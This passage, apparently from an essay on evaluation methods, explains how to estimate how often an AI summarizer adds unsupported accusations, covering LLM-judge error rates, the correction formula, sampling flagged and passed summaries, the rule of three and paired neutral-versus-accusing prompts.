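These assumptions aren't especially pessimistic. GPT-5's results on VeriGray, where roughly one in six sentences was unfaithful, imply a specificity of about 94%. At a prevalence of 2%, only about 19% of its flags would be right, compared with 70% on VeriGray. Gnadt and colleagues got the best result in their main experiments with the open model Gemma 4 26B, which missed 26% of the criminal posts and had an implied specificity of about 86%. At a prevalence of 2%, about 10% of its flags would be right.

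For rare problems, reducing false alarms matters more than catching every case. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts break a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. They design their prompts to minimize false alarms while keeping recall above a set level.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a standard correction can recover the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which dates from 1978:

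true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected estimate is (0.112 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.012/0.60 = 2%. But it is very sensitive to errors in specificity. Assuming 91% instead of 90% would raise the estimate to 3.6%, and assuming 89% would lower it to 0.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a poor judge.

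A safer method is to use the judge only to choose which summaries people check. In the example, reviewers could read all 1,120 flagged summaries and a random 1,000 of the 8,880 that passed. They would find 140 cases in the first group and expect about seven in the second. Each of those seven represents 8.88 summaries, so together they represent about 60 missed cases. The estimated rate is therefore (140 + 60)/10,000 = 2%. Dobi and colleagues use the same principle when they sample risky posts more often and then give each one less weight. The estimate still varies by chance because it depends on the few cases found among the summaries that passed.

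### What no cases in 300 would prove

If reviewers check 300 summaries and find no unsupported accusations, the true rate could still be close to 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. At a rate of 0.5%, it would be 22%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the rule of three, a shortcut medical researchers use. If none of n patients has a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 patients. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. An evaluator needs 299 clean results to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a system with a 1% failure rate. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate is harder. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds between them by a factor of ten takes 458 clean results.

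These figures assume that the results are nearly independent. Ten summaries of each of 30 articles make 300 summaries, but if none of the articles invites suspicion, finding no unsupported imputations is weak evidence about how the summarizer handles articles that do.

They also assume that reviewers notice every case. The upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.4% if reviewers catch only 70% of cases, and to about 5% if they catch 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested an LLM judge on conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a rate near zero from a judge with such low recall is uninformative about the true rate. Kaur adds that the rate depends on the scoring rule. If an evaluator counted only outright statements of guilt, C would pass, and a clean result would not rule out hints.

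### A paired test for a tilt towards wrongdoing

A rate shows how often a model adds accusations but not why. To test whether users' questions cause the accusations, an evaluator can have the model summarize the same articles twice, once with a neutral request, such as "Summarize this article about Norvale," and once with a request that suggests wrongdoing, such as "Did Norvale hide its losses? Summarize this article." Because the articles are the same, they can't explain a difference in how often the model adds accusations. Zhu and colleagues used this design to compare explanations of the same student's day under two prompts.

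Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 articles this way. The model adds an accusation only after the accusing question for 30 articles, only after the neutral request for 10, and after both for another 10. The rate is therefore 4% after the accusing question and 2% after the neutral request, so the accusing question adds two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. With 100 articles and the same rates, the evaluator would expect an accusation only after the accusing question for three articles and only after the neutral request for one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

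One panel of readers should score the summaries without seeing the question, so that it doesn't influence them. Their scores show whether the question changed the text. But a user does see the question, and an accusing one can change what even summary A implies. A second panel should therefore score the question and summary together, to measure what a user would take from the summary.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an openly released family of models, describes a related safety test. The testers asked about a lawsuit that didn't exist, to see whether the models would make up details about a private person. The models almost always rejected the premise, except in the one language tested that has little training data. A paired test should therefore cover several languages. It should also include accusations that the article neither confirms nor refutes, since those may be harder for a model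 to reject than a made-up lawsuit.

An accusing question may have a clear effect only because the model agrees with whatever users suggest. A third request can test this: "Did Norvale change its auditor to be more open with investors? Summarize this article." If this flattering question adds about as many flattering motives as the accusing question adds accusing ones, the model tends to agree with users. If the accusing question has a much larger effect, that is evidence that the model leans towards implying wrongdoing.

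Counting flattering motives also helps with neutral requests. A model that often adds "to conceal a loss" and seldom "to improve its accounts" may only be giving the explanation that best fits the article, so the test also needs articles that suggest a favourable motive. For example, an article might report that Norvale raised its workers' pay in March and won an award for good employers in May. A model that adds whichever motive fits best would write that Norvale raised pay because it valued its workers, while a model biased towards imputing wrongdoing would more often write that it did so to win the award.

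The two sets of articles have to be equally suggestive, which the evaluator can check by asking readers what they infer from each. People should also write summaries of the same articles. Researchers studying the whistleblower Stephan could tell that Gemma named malicious motives unusually rarely only because they had people's answers for comparison. If journalists described the pay rise as a publicity stunt as often as the model did, the model would be no more inclined to see wrongdoing than they were.
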